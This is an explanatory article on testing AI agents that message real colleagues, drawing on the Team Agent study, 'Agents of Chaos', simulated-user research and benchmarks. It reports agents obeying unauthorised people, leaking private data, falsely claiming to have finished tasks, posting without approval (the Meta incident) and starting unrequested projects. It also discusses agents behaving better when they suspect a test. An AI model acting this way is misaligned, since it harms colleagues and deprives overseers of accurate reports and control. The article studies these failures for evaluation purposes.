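# Testing AI agents that write to real colleagues

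## Agents that write to colleagues, and why testing them is hard

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses an action, carries it out through a software tool, and uses the result to choose the next one. Some agents act mainly by sending messages. They remind people of deadlines, answer questions in team chats, arrange meetings, file tickets and chase approvals, and the people they write to are employees with their own work to do. Several companies began selling such agents in 2026. An organisation that wants to use one needs to know beforehand how it will behave, but the usual methods of software testing are hard to apply because the agent's effects depend largely on how colleagues react to it.

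### What the agents read and do

In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which puts its model Claude into channels in Slack, a workplace chat service. Anyone in a channel can give Claude a task by typing its name. According to Anthropic's *How it works*, Claude reads its own thread and the channel's history, searches the rest of the workspace, and posts the result where the whole channel can see it. It can also post in other public channels it belongs to. Administrators can connect it to code repositories, ticket trackers and data warehouses. Anthropic's *Tag @Claude in. Get results back in the thread* lists following up until somebody grants an approval as a common use.

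Claude Tag can also send *proactive messages*, which are messages an agent sends without a request. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes an optional "ambient" setting in which Claude passes on news it expects people to need and follows up on threads that have gone quiet. At first, a small classifier looked at each new message by itself and decided only whether Claude should act. Since the update described in Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026), Claude reads the wider channel and chooses one of four responses: a short reply, longer work in a thread, routing the message to work already under way, or silence. Silence is meant to be the usual choice, and the company writes that "an annoying agent is worse than an unhelpful one."

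Slackbot, Slack's own assistant, has a similar reach to Claude Tag but much less freedom. Slack tells customers that it draws on all the public information in a workspace, plus any private information its user can open. With the user's approval, it can send messages in that person's name, add people to channels and archive channels, and Slack has since added emails and calendar events. Slack promises to require approval for every such action. Slackbot also runs on Claude, according to VentureBeat's *Slack adds 30 AI features to Slackbot*, so the two products differ less in their model than in what they are permitted to do. *Live authority* is permission for an agent to send messages or take actions that reach real people without prior approval of each one. Claude Tag has live authority when its ambient setting is on, while Slackbot mostly lacks it.

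Two newer chat services make the agent a member. The financial company Block released Buzz in July 2026. Each agent on Buzz has its own account and permissions and takes part in conversations much as a colleague would, according to SiliconANGLE's *Block launches Buzz, an open-source workspace for humans and AI agents* (2026). Teams can bring in agents built on several companies' software, Hajdari reports in *Forget Slack and Teams*. Agents on the other service, Ando, follow discussions, talk to one another and step in unasked. In *Cette messagerie veut faire des agents IA de vrais collègues de travail*, Legouge (2026) asks whether they will make work smoother or just add noise, which a test ought to be able to answer.

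### A team has no copy

A coding agent is comparatively easy to test because anyone with access to a software project's repository can copy all of its code. When Claude Tag works on code, Anthropic starts the session from a fresh clone of the repository in a sandbox, a disposable computer in the cloud. Claude edits the clone, runs the code and usually returns a draft pull request, a proposed change that a person can inspect before accepting. Damage to the clone doesn't affect the original, so a tester can give an agent the same bug a hundred times from the same starting point, run the project's automatic checks after each attempt, and throw the results away.

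Nobody can copy a team of ten people, complete with their unfinished projects, opinions of one another and lunch conversations, to test whether they would resent a reminder. Claude Tag keeps its code in a sandbox that disappears when the conversation goes idle, but its replies go into the live thread and stay there.

People also can't fully take back a message. Chat services let them delete messages, but a colleague who has read that her project may lose its budget will still know it, and she may have called her manager before the message was deleted. (Likewise, when a person deletes a reply that Claude has already read, Claude keeps the version it read.) A test on real people therefore changes them, so a second run on the same team starts from different conditions.

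### What the agent's quality depends on

Let *h* be the history the agent can see, *m* the message it writes, and *r* the recipient's reaction. The message is empty when the agent stays silent. The reaction can be a written reply, silence, or an action outside the chat, such as signing an invoice. The same history and message can lead to different reactions, so let P(*r* | *h*, *m*) be the probability of *r* given *h* and *m*. After each reaction, *m* and *r* become part of the history, which the agent uses to write its next message.

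Now give every outcome a value V(*h*, *m*, *r*), which covers whatever follows from it later. The quality of a message is its average value over all the reactions it might get:

Q(*h*, *m*) = Σ P(*r* | *h*, *m*) × V(*h*, *m*, *r*), summed over every possible *r*.

Suppose an agent could send a manager a private reminder about a purchase that awaits her approval. In this invented example, approval today gains the team 10 points and the interruption loses it 1. If the reminder raises the chance of approval today from 30 to 50 per cent, sending it is better than staying silent by 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 point. But if the manager is waiting for a figure from the finance department, and has told the team so in person, the reminder doesn't change the chance of approval and sending it loses 1 point. The visible history and the wording of the reminder can be identical in both cases, so a reviewer can't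 tell from them which case applies. The reviewer needs to know how often each case occurs, which is a fact about P.

Nobody can write P down. People know things that are not in *h*, and *h* itself has gaps. When someone mentions Claude partway through a long thread, it gets only a window of the messages. Claude also stops reading a channel after about 100 top-level messages have arrived since its last contribution, until someone mentions it again. One colleague welcomes a nudge that another finds insulting. P also shifts with experience, because a team that got three pointless reminders on Monday will treat Tuesday's differently. Chat archives are of limited help because they hold people's answers to each other, and a reminder from a program may not have the same effect as the same words from the team lead.

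Mistakes about P also accumulate over a conversation. If a tester guesses the first reaction wrong, the agent's second message responds to a history that would never have happened, and its third responds to a history that is even less realistic.

Anthropic's own assessment of Claude Tag has this problem. The company grades Claude's decisions to speak or stay silent against a rubric that includes how useful the comment is, how confident Claude is in it, and whether a person is better suited to respond. It reports that the wider context made Claude roughly 30% better at these decisions, but doesn't say what the percentage measures. A grader using such a rubric can judge *m* in light of *h*, but without seeing the engineers' reactions, *r*, has to guess whether they were glad of the interruption.

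### The available test methods

The setup steps for Claude Tag end with a test in a private channel to confirm that it works. This is sensible and will catch a broken connection, but it reveals little about channels where people aren't expecting a test message. Fuller methods differ in how they handle the reactions, *r*. The tester can replace P with a substitute, do without reactions, or let real people supply them and bear the consequences.

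| Method | How it works | Are the incoming messages real? | Does anyone real receive the agent's message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated colleague (or simulated user) | A language model plays the person on the other side of the conversation | No | No |
| Replay | The agent gets recorded message history, and the tester examines what it would have written next | Yes, but old | No |
| Shadow mode | The agent runs on live incoming messages while none of its output reaches anyone | Yes | No |
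| Dry run | The agent goes through its whole procedure up to the point of sending, and software logs the action instead of performing it | Yes, unless the tester feeds in invented ones | No |
| Approved draft | The agent writes a message that a person must accept before it goes out | Yes | Yes, if the person accepts it |
| Canary rollout | The agent gets live authority over a small group first, and the organisation widens it only if measurements stay acceptable | Yes | Yes, mainly in the small group |

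The missing combination is invented messages with real recipients. Laboratory experiments roughly offer this, but *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers often assemble the teams from strangers.

Simulating a colleague is the only one of these methods that produces a whole conversation at no risk to anybody. It does this by replacing P with a language model's imitation of P. It also raises the problem of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. An agent that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer with simulated colleagues than it is with real ones.

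Replay uses messages from a recorded conversation between real people. The tester keeps the first part of the conversation, the *prefix*, fixed, and the agent writes the next message. The *divergence point* is the first message at which the agent departs from the record, and the recorded replies after it no longer apply. Suppose a project lead once asked a colleague for some figures by Friday, and the colleague agreed. If the agent asks for them by this afternoon instead, the colleague's recorded "yes" is an answer to a different request, and the rest of the recording follows from that request.

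Shadow mode and dry runs overlap, and an organisation can use both at once. Shadow mode refers to where the input comes from, while a dry run refers to how far the procedure goes. In a dry run of a meeting request, the agent checks the calendars, picks a time and fills in the invitation, but the software stops the invitation from being sent. A tester can then see exactly what the agent was about to do, but not how the invited people would have reacted.

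Only approved drafts and canary rollouts draw reactions from P itself. With approved drafts, P sees only messages that a person let through and may have reworded, so the reactions may make the agent look better than it is. In a canary rollout, messages go out without that screening. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) recommends something similar to a canary rollout: begin with a baseline profile in a few channels, read the audit trail, and extend access one grant at a time. The company also reports that the teams that get the most out of Claude do the opposite, granting generous access at the start and cutting back later. A canary group is hard to isolate because the agent can affect people outside the group that has it, which is called *interference*. If the agent in one team books meetings with members of another, the second team no longer shows what work is like without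 the agent.

### A follow-up agent for 400 people

A made-up company with 400 employees in 40 teams of ten will serve as an example for these methods. Its follow-up agent reads the team channels, calendars and shared documents, looking for questions and tasks that nobody has dealt with. It sends about 200 messages a day, counting each meeting invitation and each document it shares as a message. That is about five per team per day, or about 1,000 across the company in a working week.

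An *action class* is a kind of action that the company can authorise separately. The follow-up agent has four: answering questions in a channel, sending private reminders, booking meetings and sharing documents. Claude Tag already separates actions this way to some degree. If a user asks in a private conversation for a post in a channel, that user must approve the post, but if the request comes from within a channel, Claude Tag adds a line under the post naming the person who asked.

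The classes should be kept apart because their mistakes have different effects. A wrong answer in a channel reaches everyone there, but somebody may correct it within minutes. A private reminder reaches only one person, so no bystander will notice if it is wrong. A needless meeting wastes the time of everyone who attends. If the agent shares the wrong document, it can withdraw access afterwards, but anyone who has opened the file has already seen its contents.

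A message from the follow-up agent counts as *harmful* if it gives information to someone who should not have it, leads a recipient to act on a false statement, or commits a person to something they have not agreed to. Clumsy or unnecessary reminders are a nuisance, and the company should count them too, but they are not harmful in this sense.

An agent can disclose information to the wrong audience without breaking any access rule. Suppose someone in a team channel asks why the office move is late. The agent finds in a planning document that the company intends to close one of the teams, and it says so, accurately and politely, in front of the people concerned. Claude Tag, for instance, ties access to the channel rather than to the person asking, so a member who cannot open a code repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's profile allows it. Anthropic says administrators can limit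 each profile to what the least-privileged member may see, and it plans to add checks on the individual user. Until an organisation adds limits like these, an agent with correctly set permissions can still send a harmful message.

A reviewer who knows who is in the channel and what each person is allowed to know can recognise a disclosure from *h* and *m* alone, so a replay or a shadow run can expose it before it harms anyone. But the company needs *r* to learn whether a colleague acted on a false statement or whether reminders speed up approvals.

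The rarity of harmful messages is a harder problem. If one message in a thousand is harmful, the follow-up agent produces about one a week, and more than a third of weeks would have none even if messages failed independently. They probably do not, because the 25 messages that a team receives in a week draw on the same channels, documents and permissions. One outsider in a channel can turn a whole series of otherwise good answers into disclosures. This correlation reduces the *effective sample size*, which is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones collected. If all the messages within a team turned out well or badly together, a week's 1,000 messages would have an effective sample size of at most 40.

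## What went wrong when agents joined real teams

Before choosing a test, the made-up company needs to know what kinds of mistakes its follow-up agent is likely to make. Google put a similar agent, called Team Agent, into more than 20 of its own teams for five months, and Qadri and colleagues describe what team members thought of it in a September 2026 paper. Many of the failures they report would have passed an ordinary check of facts and permissions.

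### Google's Team Agent

Team Agent had its own account, and a team could give it the same access as a human colleague if its members had consented. It worked in chats, shared documents, code repositories and bug trackers. It answered questions, summarised threads, filed bugs and scheduled meetings, either on request or unprompted. It also sent people private feedback about how they wrote to each other. Google instructed it to be friendly and let it react to messages with emojis.

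Over the five months, the teams and the agent produced more than 41,000 conversational turns, and the agent gave more than 11,000 responses. For 20 teams, that is about five responses per team per working day, the same as the follow-up agent's rate. The rate in active teams was probably higher, since some people had used Team Agent for only a week when the researchers spoke to them.

The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams in June and July 2026, for about 45 minutes each. Eleven of the people were software engineers, and the rest were researchers and program or product managers. The interviewers deliberately picked some people who liked the agent and some who didn't, and asked everyone for an occasion when it had helped and another when it had done damage. The balance of good and bad stories therefore comes partly from the questions, and dividing the number of bad stories by 11,000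 would not give a failure rate.

Everyone interviewed came from a team that had adopted the agent, at one technology company where staff are used to trying new AI. Teams that refused it might have reported different experiences. Some of Team Agent's developers co-wrote the paper, but separate researchers at the company did the recruiting and analysis, and the developers saw only the findings and anonymised quotations. A bigger weakness is that the study relies on people's own accounts. Nobody measured, for example, whether a team wrote less in its chat after the agent arrived.

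Participants did find the agent useful, mostly for the administrative work around a project. When a technical lead asked it for a good design document, it found one that had gone unnoticed in the chat for a month, and the lead approved it. In a channel of 1,500 people, it persuaded two who were dominating the conversation to continue in a side thread. It also found a fault in a way that one engineer thought no human would have tried. Another participant called it a "lifesaver" but also described how it had wasted a group of developers' morning.

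The failures differ in what a tester would need to know to foresee them. Some depend on *unwritten knowledge*, which people on the team have but which is missing from the agent's visible history *h* or only implied there. Others depend on *people's reactions*, *r*, to a message that may look good. Others depend on *change over weeks*, as the team gets used to the agent and behaves differently around it. A single incident can involve more than one of these.

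### Unwritten knowledge

One participant had a poster in the team's folder that they didn't want anyone to see yet. When someone in the chat asked how it was going, the participant said it looked good and they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted a link to the poster. It had permission to open the file, it chose the right file, and the link was relevant to the conversation. An outside grader would probably have rated the message highly, even though the poster's owner would have stopped it from being sent.

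Team Agent made other mistakes because it didn't know how a team uses its documents. It cited old or speculative notes as if they were settled policy. It marked differences between versions of documents as contradictions, although the team had just revised its plans. Developers came in the next day to a pile of notifications and spent the morning going through comments about errors that didn't exist. Team Agent also turned informal brainstorming into new documents, many of which nobody opened.

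In another team, the agent tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. An organisation chart would have shown that this person was in charge of the team, but not that vice presidents don't normally deal with individual bugs. A reviewer who saw only one of these tags might have assumed there was a reason for it.

In principle, a test could catch all of these mistakes before anything is sent, because they are visible in the message. But the reviewer has to know what the team knows. An outside contractor could check whether a document shared by the follow-up agent answers the question, but only someone close to the work could say whether it was ready for others to see. Even insiders will sometimes disagree, and one participant said that engineers could not always tell which information to share widely and which to keep within the group.

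Restricting what the agent can read doesn't fully solve this. Google kept people's private conversations with Team Agent out of the context it used in group chats. This protected confidences but also withheld information that would have helped. One participant compared the agent to a good program manager, who learns things privately from each team member and uses them discreetly in team discussions.

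Agents do worse when people try to make them fail. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on isolated machines, with email accounts, persistent files, the ability to run commands, and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks, and many tried to break them. The paper describes eleven cases in detail, along with several attempts that the agents resisted. Agents followed instructions from people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information and damaged their own owners' systems. One refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked for it directly, then disclosed the entire email that contained it. Another said it would reply only by email while posting about the same matter in a public channel.

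These agents were early prototypes with unusually broad powers, and the researchers were looking for single examples of failure, so the study gives no failure rates. The agents often failed to keep track of who could see which channel, which suggests that the poster was not a freak accident. This failure, at least, is easy to test for, because each channel has a list of members.

Agents in the same study also said they had finished tasks when they had not. One said it had deleted a secret, but its owner could still see the email in the mailbox. A tester can catch this without knowing anything about the team, by giving the agent a copy of the mailbox where it can actually delete emails and then checking whether the email is gone. Reading the agent's messages would not be enough, because a false report looks the same as a true one.

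### People's reactions

Team Agent sometimes offered to arrange a meeting when a chat discussion grew long. One participant appreciated this during a drawn-out exchange. Another was irritated that the agent treated the discussion as a dispute to be settled elsewhere when people were only adding points of view. A third pointed out that such an offer creates a "social obligation", because somebody then has to turn down a meeting with a colleague that neither of them had wanted. A reviewer reading the offer would find it polite and sensible, since most of the harm is the awkwardness that follows.

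Private feedback divided people more sharply. When an engineering lead told Team Agent in front of the team to stop talking, it messaged the lead privately to ask that such criticism be made in private. The lead was impressed and showed the message to the group, and one member took it as a sign that the agent had feelings. In another team, a private message objecting to the tone of a sarcastic joke "freaked" a participant out. Some people wanted an agent that would challenge them, while others thought that only a human manager should give feedback. The agent's emojis and friendly manner made some people trust it more but seemed false to others.

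A test that gives each message one score will miss this. Suppose a private reminder from the follow-up agent is worth 5 points to half its recipients and minus 5 to the other half. The average is zero, so the message would appear to make no difference, even though it pleased half the staff and annoyed the rest. The company would do better to find out which people want the reminder.

An agent's reply can keep colleagues from helping. One participant described a "bystander effect" after people asked for help in the chat. Team Agent would respond, colleagues would assume that someone was dealing with the problem, and the person asking got no help. This can happen even when the agent's response contains no errors, and the conversation record can't show the reply a colleague would otherwise have written.

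A mistake can also be visible before it causes harm, with the amount of harm depending on what the reader does. The Information reported such a case at Meta, where an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that another employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) says that the advice was inaccurate and that only the employee who requested it should have seen it. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that a second employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours unauthorised staff could reach systems holding sensitive company and user data. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that no user data was mishandled.

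An expert could have found the error in that answer before it went out. How much the error mattered depended on whether anyone trusted the answer enough to act on it. If everyone had ignored it, Meta would only have had a wrong answer in a forum, which is common.

People's reactions can also push an agent from a reasonable first message into unreasonable later ones. In one case that Shapira and colleagues describe, an agent had named several researchers in a public post without asking them. One of them complained, and the agent apologised and offered to remove the name. This reply was proportionate, and a test that stopped there would have missed what followed. The researcher rejected the offer and kept demanding more. The agent deleted names and other details from its stored memory, showed what it had removed, and eventually agreed to leave the server.

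Testers can only guess at reactions like these before a message goes out. Many other reactions, such as people's dislike of insults, are easy to predict without a trial. The cases above are difficult because sensible people wanted opposite things, or because the harm came from something that wasn't done.

### Timing

People may welcome a message at one moment and dismiss it at another. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, using an assistant built into a code editor from the software company JetBrains. Fifteen professional developers used it on their own projects over five working days. The researchers recorded 5,732 interaction points, including 229 times the assistant offered help without being asked.

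It made these suggestions at three points in the work. Developers opened 52% of the suggestions that appeared after they committed changes (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history) and 46% of those that appeared after they gave the editor's AI an ambiguous instruction. When they had just declined an edit by the AI, they opened 31% and actively dismissed 62%. One participant said it felt like advertising.

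A plausible explanation is that people are more open to suggestions when they have just finished something, but the study does not isolate timing, because the assistant offered different things at different moments. After a commit it offered to review the work, while after a declined edit it offered more help with something the developer had just rejected. The assistant also made only 39 offers after declined edits, on at most 18 computers, so a few irritated developers could account for much of the difference. Engagement stayed steady throughout, but only 8 of the 18 computers were still active by the fifth day, so the people who disliked the assistant may have already left.

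Developers also responded faster to unprompted suggestions, in 45.4 seconds on average, compared with 101.4 seconds for those they had requested. But the content again differed. More of the requested suggestions were example snippets that a developer had to adapt, while most of the unprompted ones were ready-made changes. Opening a suggestion or accepting it quickly also doesn't show that it was good, as only 27% of participants rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable.

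Software records each commit, so a tester can check in advance whether an agent waits for one before it speaks. Team chats seldom have such clear boundaries. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) introduces PITCH, a test set built from unscripted group conversations in which the participants judged when a contribution would be timely. Current models often stepped in too early, but the participants also disagreed about the right moment. The groups were small, fairly equal in status and mostly from research and social circles in the United States. People in a channel with a manager and nine subordinates may have quite different ideas about when an agent should speak.

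The follow-up agent could therefore wait until a meeting has ended before sending a reminder about it, and a test could confirm that it does. The recipient may still not be ready for the reminder then.

### Change over weeks

People in the Team Agent study described some effects that came from the agent's presence rather than from any one message. Several felt watched. One had worked to make the team's chat a place for candid conversation and found that the agent undermined this. Another felt pressure to be positive all the time in case the agent complained about their tone. A third suspected that the team was using its chat less. Some people moved sensitive conversations, including ones about hiring, into side channels that the agent could not see.

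Moving a conversation where the agent can't see it is a reasonable way to protect it, but it leaves the agent with a less complete record. If a team discusses its doubts about a project elsewhere, the agent sees only the confident version in the main channel and is more likely to repeat it to the wrong people. The move can also mislead anyone measuring the agent's success, because a chat where people no longer speak freely may contain fewer complaints, making the agent appear to have improved.

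Trust in an agent also changes over time. One participant learned early not to trust Team Agent and started to ignore it. Others compared the agent to a new employee, who starts with easy tasks and gets more freedom after doing them well, and some thought an agent should earn freedom the same way. First impressions can also be too harsh. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a five-week experiment with student teams, found that ratings of an agent's helpfulness and of the team's collaboration changed on different timescales, so a single session could miss part of the agent's effect.

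Inspecting messages before they are sent cannot reveal these changes. A reviewer could approve everything the follow-up agent wrote in a day and still not know whether people would be avoiding the channel by the end of the next month. A short trial with real recipients would also miss the changes if it ended before people's habits shifted. The company would have to keep observing how people use the chat, and asking them about it, long after the agent joined.

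The agent may change during that time too. Google kept adjusting Team Agent while the teams were using it. When one participant asked it to respond less often, it agreed, but the participant could not tell where in its memory the instruction was stored or whether it would last. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could rewrite their own operating instructions. Two of them were told to respond to each other's messages and kept doing so for at least nine days, during which they set up a coordination project that nobody had asked for.

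## Simulated colleagues and simulated workplaces

A company can look for many of the mistakes that Google's teams reported by testing an agent in a simulated workplace, away from its own staff. A simulated workplace is a set of invented mailboxes, chats, calendars and files in which the agent can read and write freely. It mainly tests whether the agent can do the job, while simulated colleagues are supposed to show how people will respond to the agent. Several studies from 2026 gave simulated and real people the same tasks to see whether their responses match.

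### An invented company with known answers

*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoBuddy-Bench, a Microsoft benchmark for agents that look for their own work, as the follow-up agent does. Some earlier benchmarks also simulated colleagues and events at work, but they gave the agent its task at the start. In AutoBuddy-Bench, the agent receives one employee's workspace as it stood on a certain day and has to work out what that employee owes other people, then do it.

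A generator builds the simulated company in stages, starting with a short specification of the business, the number of staff, the computer systems and the period to cover. It then gives the staff dated job histories, projects and access rights, and adds a history of events. In one illustration, three training runs of an AI model finish in a laboratory where a rule forbids comparing runs that used different data. Run B has the best result but used more data than the others. Ordinary code applies the rule to the records and returns Run A as the one the laboratory should promote.

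The generator then produces what the responsible engineer would see that day. A request to choose a run arrives among other messages, including a task meant for a colleague, a thread somebody has already answered and an automated notice. A language model writes the company's documents, but the generator keeps the correct decision out of everything the agent can open. The agent should find the request, check what data each run used, and email the lead to recommend Run A.

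Scoring has two steps. First, the agent lists the tasks it has found, and a task counts as found if the agent cites the message containing the request. The agent then carries out each of these tasks in a new session with permission to make changes, and a program compares the workspace before and after. An email counts only if it reached the right mailbox. An agent that only says it has finished earns little or nothing, so the benchmark would detect false reports like those Shapira and colleagues' agents gave about deleted emails.

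The main score is the average over all tasks, with a zero for each task the agent missed. Chen and colleagues tested 17 models, three times each, on 120 tasks belonging to 44 employees. Average scores ranged from 0.23 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.70 for Claude Opus 5.5, which found 95% of the tasks and scored 0.74 on those. The weakest models often missed tasks, while the strongest found nearly all of them but made mistakes carrying them out, most often in business systems, where they had to change exactly the records a policy selected.

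The main score leaves out some behaviour that colleagues would notice at once. Grok 4.7 came fourth even though it listed an average of 68 requests per run as open that somebody had already dealt with. The benchmark counts these in a separate precision figure, but it lets the agent carry out only the tasks that match real ones, so the needless messages are never sent. If the follow-up agent did this in a real company, it would remind people about questions they had answered the week before.

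The benchmark also penalises agents for asking questions, because the colleagues exist only as records of what they have already written and cannot answer. GPT-6.1 Sol found 99% of the tasks, more than any other model, but came seventh because it stopped to ask, or reported that it was stuck, in 41% of those it attempted. In one case, the same person asked by email for all unsent invoices of 1,500 or more to be sent, whatever their due date, and asked in chat for unsent invoices past their due date to be sent. These were separate requests, each with its own correct outcome, but GPT-6 Luna treated them as conflicting, asked which rule applied, and scored zero on both. Many managers would prefer an agent that asked to one that guessed, especially before it had earned their trust.

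AutoBuddy-Bench checks whether a message or document reached exactly the right people, which is relevant to disclosures. It doesn't measure tone, timing or annoyance. A company could use it to rule out agents that lose track of tasks or write to the wrong mailbox, but the company couldn't infer from a high score whether anyone wanted the messages.

### Simulated people who reply late

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that helps an organiser arrange university seminars, which involves agreeing dates with speakers by email. The organiser can rehearse with simulated speakers, played by language models, who reply, though not always promptly or helpfully. The organiser can add a description of each speaker, such as a famous professor who is busy and often ignores emails. A simulated day takes a minute or two. The agent proposes each step, shows which rule it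 is following and waits for approval.

In the paper's worked example, the famous professor doesn't answer at first, and another speaker asks to present by video. No rule covers video, so the agent stops and asks the organiser, who allows it. The system saves this as a rule for the next person who asks. When the professor replies, he offers a date that two other speakers also favour, while another date still has no speaker. With real speakers, an organiser might wait weeks to run into all of these problems.

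Ten people tried the simulation on two consecutive days. On a seven-point scale, their comfort with letting the agent draft emails rose from about 5.7 to nearly 6.8. Their comfort with letting it also send them rose from about 3 to only 4.3, and hardly changed for emails asking for clarification. Two organisers then used the system for three real events, approving every action themselves. Many of the rules from their rehearsals carried over, but real speakers did things the organisers had not expected, and one organiser went back to the simulation because "real life is super complex".

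By the second day, participants rated the simulation's realism at 6.75 out of 7. But Long and colleagues did not compare the simulated replies with real correspondence, and they wrote the personas in the laboratory study themselves. People may therefore have grown more comfortable with the agent because it coped with simulated speakers who were easier to handle than real ones.

This matters less for writing rules than for predicting results. A simulator used for writing rules only has to produce reactions *r* that could happen, even if it produces some of them too often. Estimating the quality Q of a message also requires the probabilities P to be right. The made-up company could use simulated colleagues to discover that its follow-up agent has no rule for people on leave. To find out how many recipients will resent a reminder, it would need evidence that the simulated colleagues resent reminders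 about as often as real ones do.

### Replacing the simulated customers with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of evidence in customer service. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model usually plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return a purchase. The agent has to follow the company's policies and make the right changes in its database. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customers instead. Three separate groups worked through the same 165 tasks with the same agent, built on GPT-5.2, and the researchers compared these people with 31 simulators.

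The people were much curter than the simulators. Of their messages, 29% had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15.3% contained polite words such as "please" or "thanks", compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's. In one task about returning an air purifier, the simulated customer gave details in complete sentences and finished in three turns, while the human typed fragments, had trouble identifying the order and needed eight turns.

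Human and simulated customers also reacted differently to mistakes. When the agent opened the wrong flight booking, a human repeated that it was the wrong one. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised for being unsure and told the agent to add three bags to a booking the agent had just said was for another trip. A simulated customer like this can hide a mistake in a test by changing the request to fit what the agent has done.

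Zhou and colleagues summarise these differences in the User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

The four D scores cover communication style, how users give out information, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each is an average over several measures. A measure with the value M for the simulator and H for people scores 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H), so equal values score 100. For politeness, the value is 49.0% for GPT-4o and 15.3% for people, which gives a score of 48.

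Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, calculate the gap at each level, and average the gaps, weighting each level by its number of tasks. Eval measures how closely the simulator's answers to a survey after the conversation match people's answers.

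The best simulator, based on DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Human groups scored 92.7 when compared with each other, a more realistic ceiling than 100. The largest shortfall was in communication style, where DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 45.1 and people 87.4. More capable models were not reliably better simulators.

The index's D scores compare averages, so a simulator whose customers are all slightly impatient could match a population in which most people are calm and a few are furious. An agent that pleases half the colleagues it writes to and annoys the other half could look harmless in such a test.

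With people, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations. Most of the general-purpose simulators gave it a higher rate, up to 77.8%. If a company had required 75%, the agent would have passed with the simulator that gave the highest rate and failed with people. Four simulators that other researchers had specially trained to imitate users or human behaviour gave lower rates than people did, so subtracting 14 points from every simulated result would not be a safe correction. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to these simulators' difficulty in following the task instructions. The four simulators' index scores were between 46.9 and 67.2.

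### Disagreements about success

τ-bench gives the agent a reward of 1 if it leaves the database in the expected state and 0 otherwise. Zhou and colleagues asked the people who had played the customers whether the agent had succeeded. They said it had in 70.6% of the conversations that received a reward of 0. Among those with a reward of 1, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Ratings of efficiency, smoothness and other qualities were almost the same whichever reward the agent had received.

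The automatic check may still have been right in some of these cases. A customer may leave satisfied without knowing that the agent changed the wrong order, and an agent that correctly refuses a forbidden refund can earn the full reward without giving the customer what they wanted. Other researchers have also found faults in some of τ-bench's tasks and rewards. But neither measure can replace the other. AutoBuddy-Bench compares records in a similar way, so a follow-up agent could pass it and still leave people dissatisfied.

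Asking a simulator to rate the agent doesn't solve this. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the scale for the agent's likeness to a human and by 18% for its overall performance. It was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the agent had completed the task.

### A persona prompt that made things worse

Zhou and colleagues tried to make a GPT-5-mini simulator behave more like the people in the study. On 50 tasks, they instructed it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

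| Share of the simulated or real customer's messages (%) | People | Default prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a polite word or phrase | 11.0 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 6.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Contains a long dash | 1.7 | 59.0 | 73.0 |
| Shows emotion or frustration | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Changes strategy | 12.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |

The simulator became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. It also showed less frustration than before, although it had been prompted to show more. Its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29. This was one prompt on a small set of tasks, so a better prompt may exist. Still, a company that told its simulated colleagues to "be busy and a little impatient" would have no reason to assume this made them more realistic.

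### Which people the simulator resembles

A simulator that matches the average customer may still misrepresent particular groups. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria work through 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. In the United States, they recruited Black speakers of African American Vernacular English and white speakers of Standard American English.

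The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The dialect gap remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The simulator's calibration error was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English, at 20.3 percentage points compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

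The simulator underestimated the agent's success on harder tasks and overestimated it on easier ones. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. The researchers chose the harder tasks after the agent had failed all five simulated attempts, and some further attempts with the same simulator would probably have succeeded. Chance could therefore explain part of the gap on the harder tasks, but this doesn't explain the gap on the easier ones.

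Simulated and human conversations also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failures of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. They blamed the user for 62.2% of the human failures. Some of these users may have misread the role they were given, a mistake real customers can't make because they aren't playing a role. But misunderstandings and half-followed instructions are also common at work, and a developer who studied only simulated failures would spend too little time on them.

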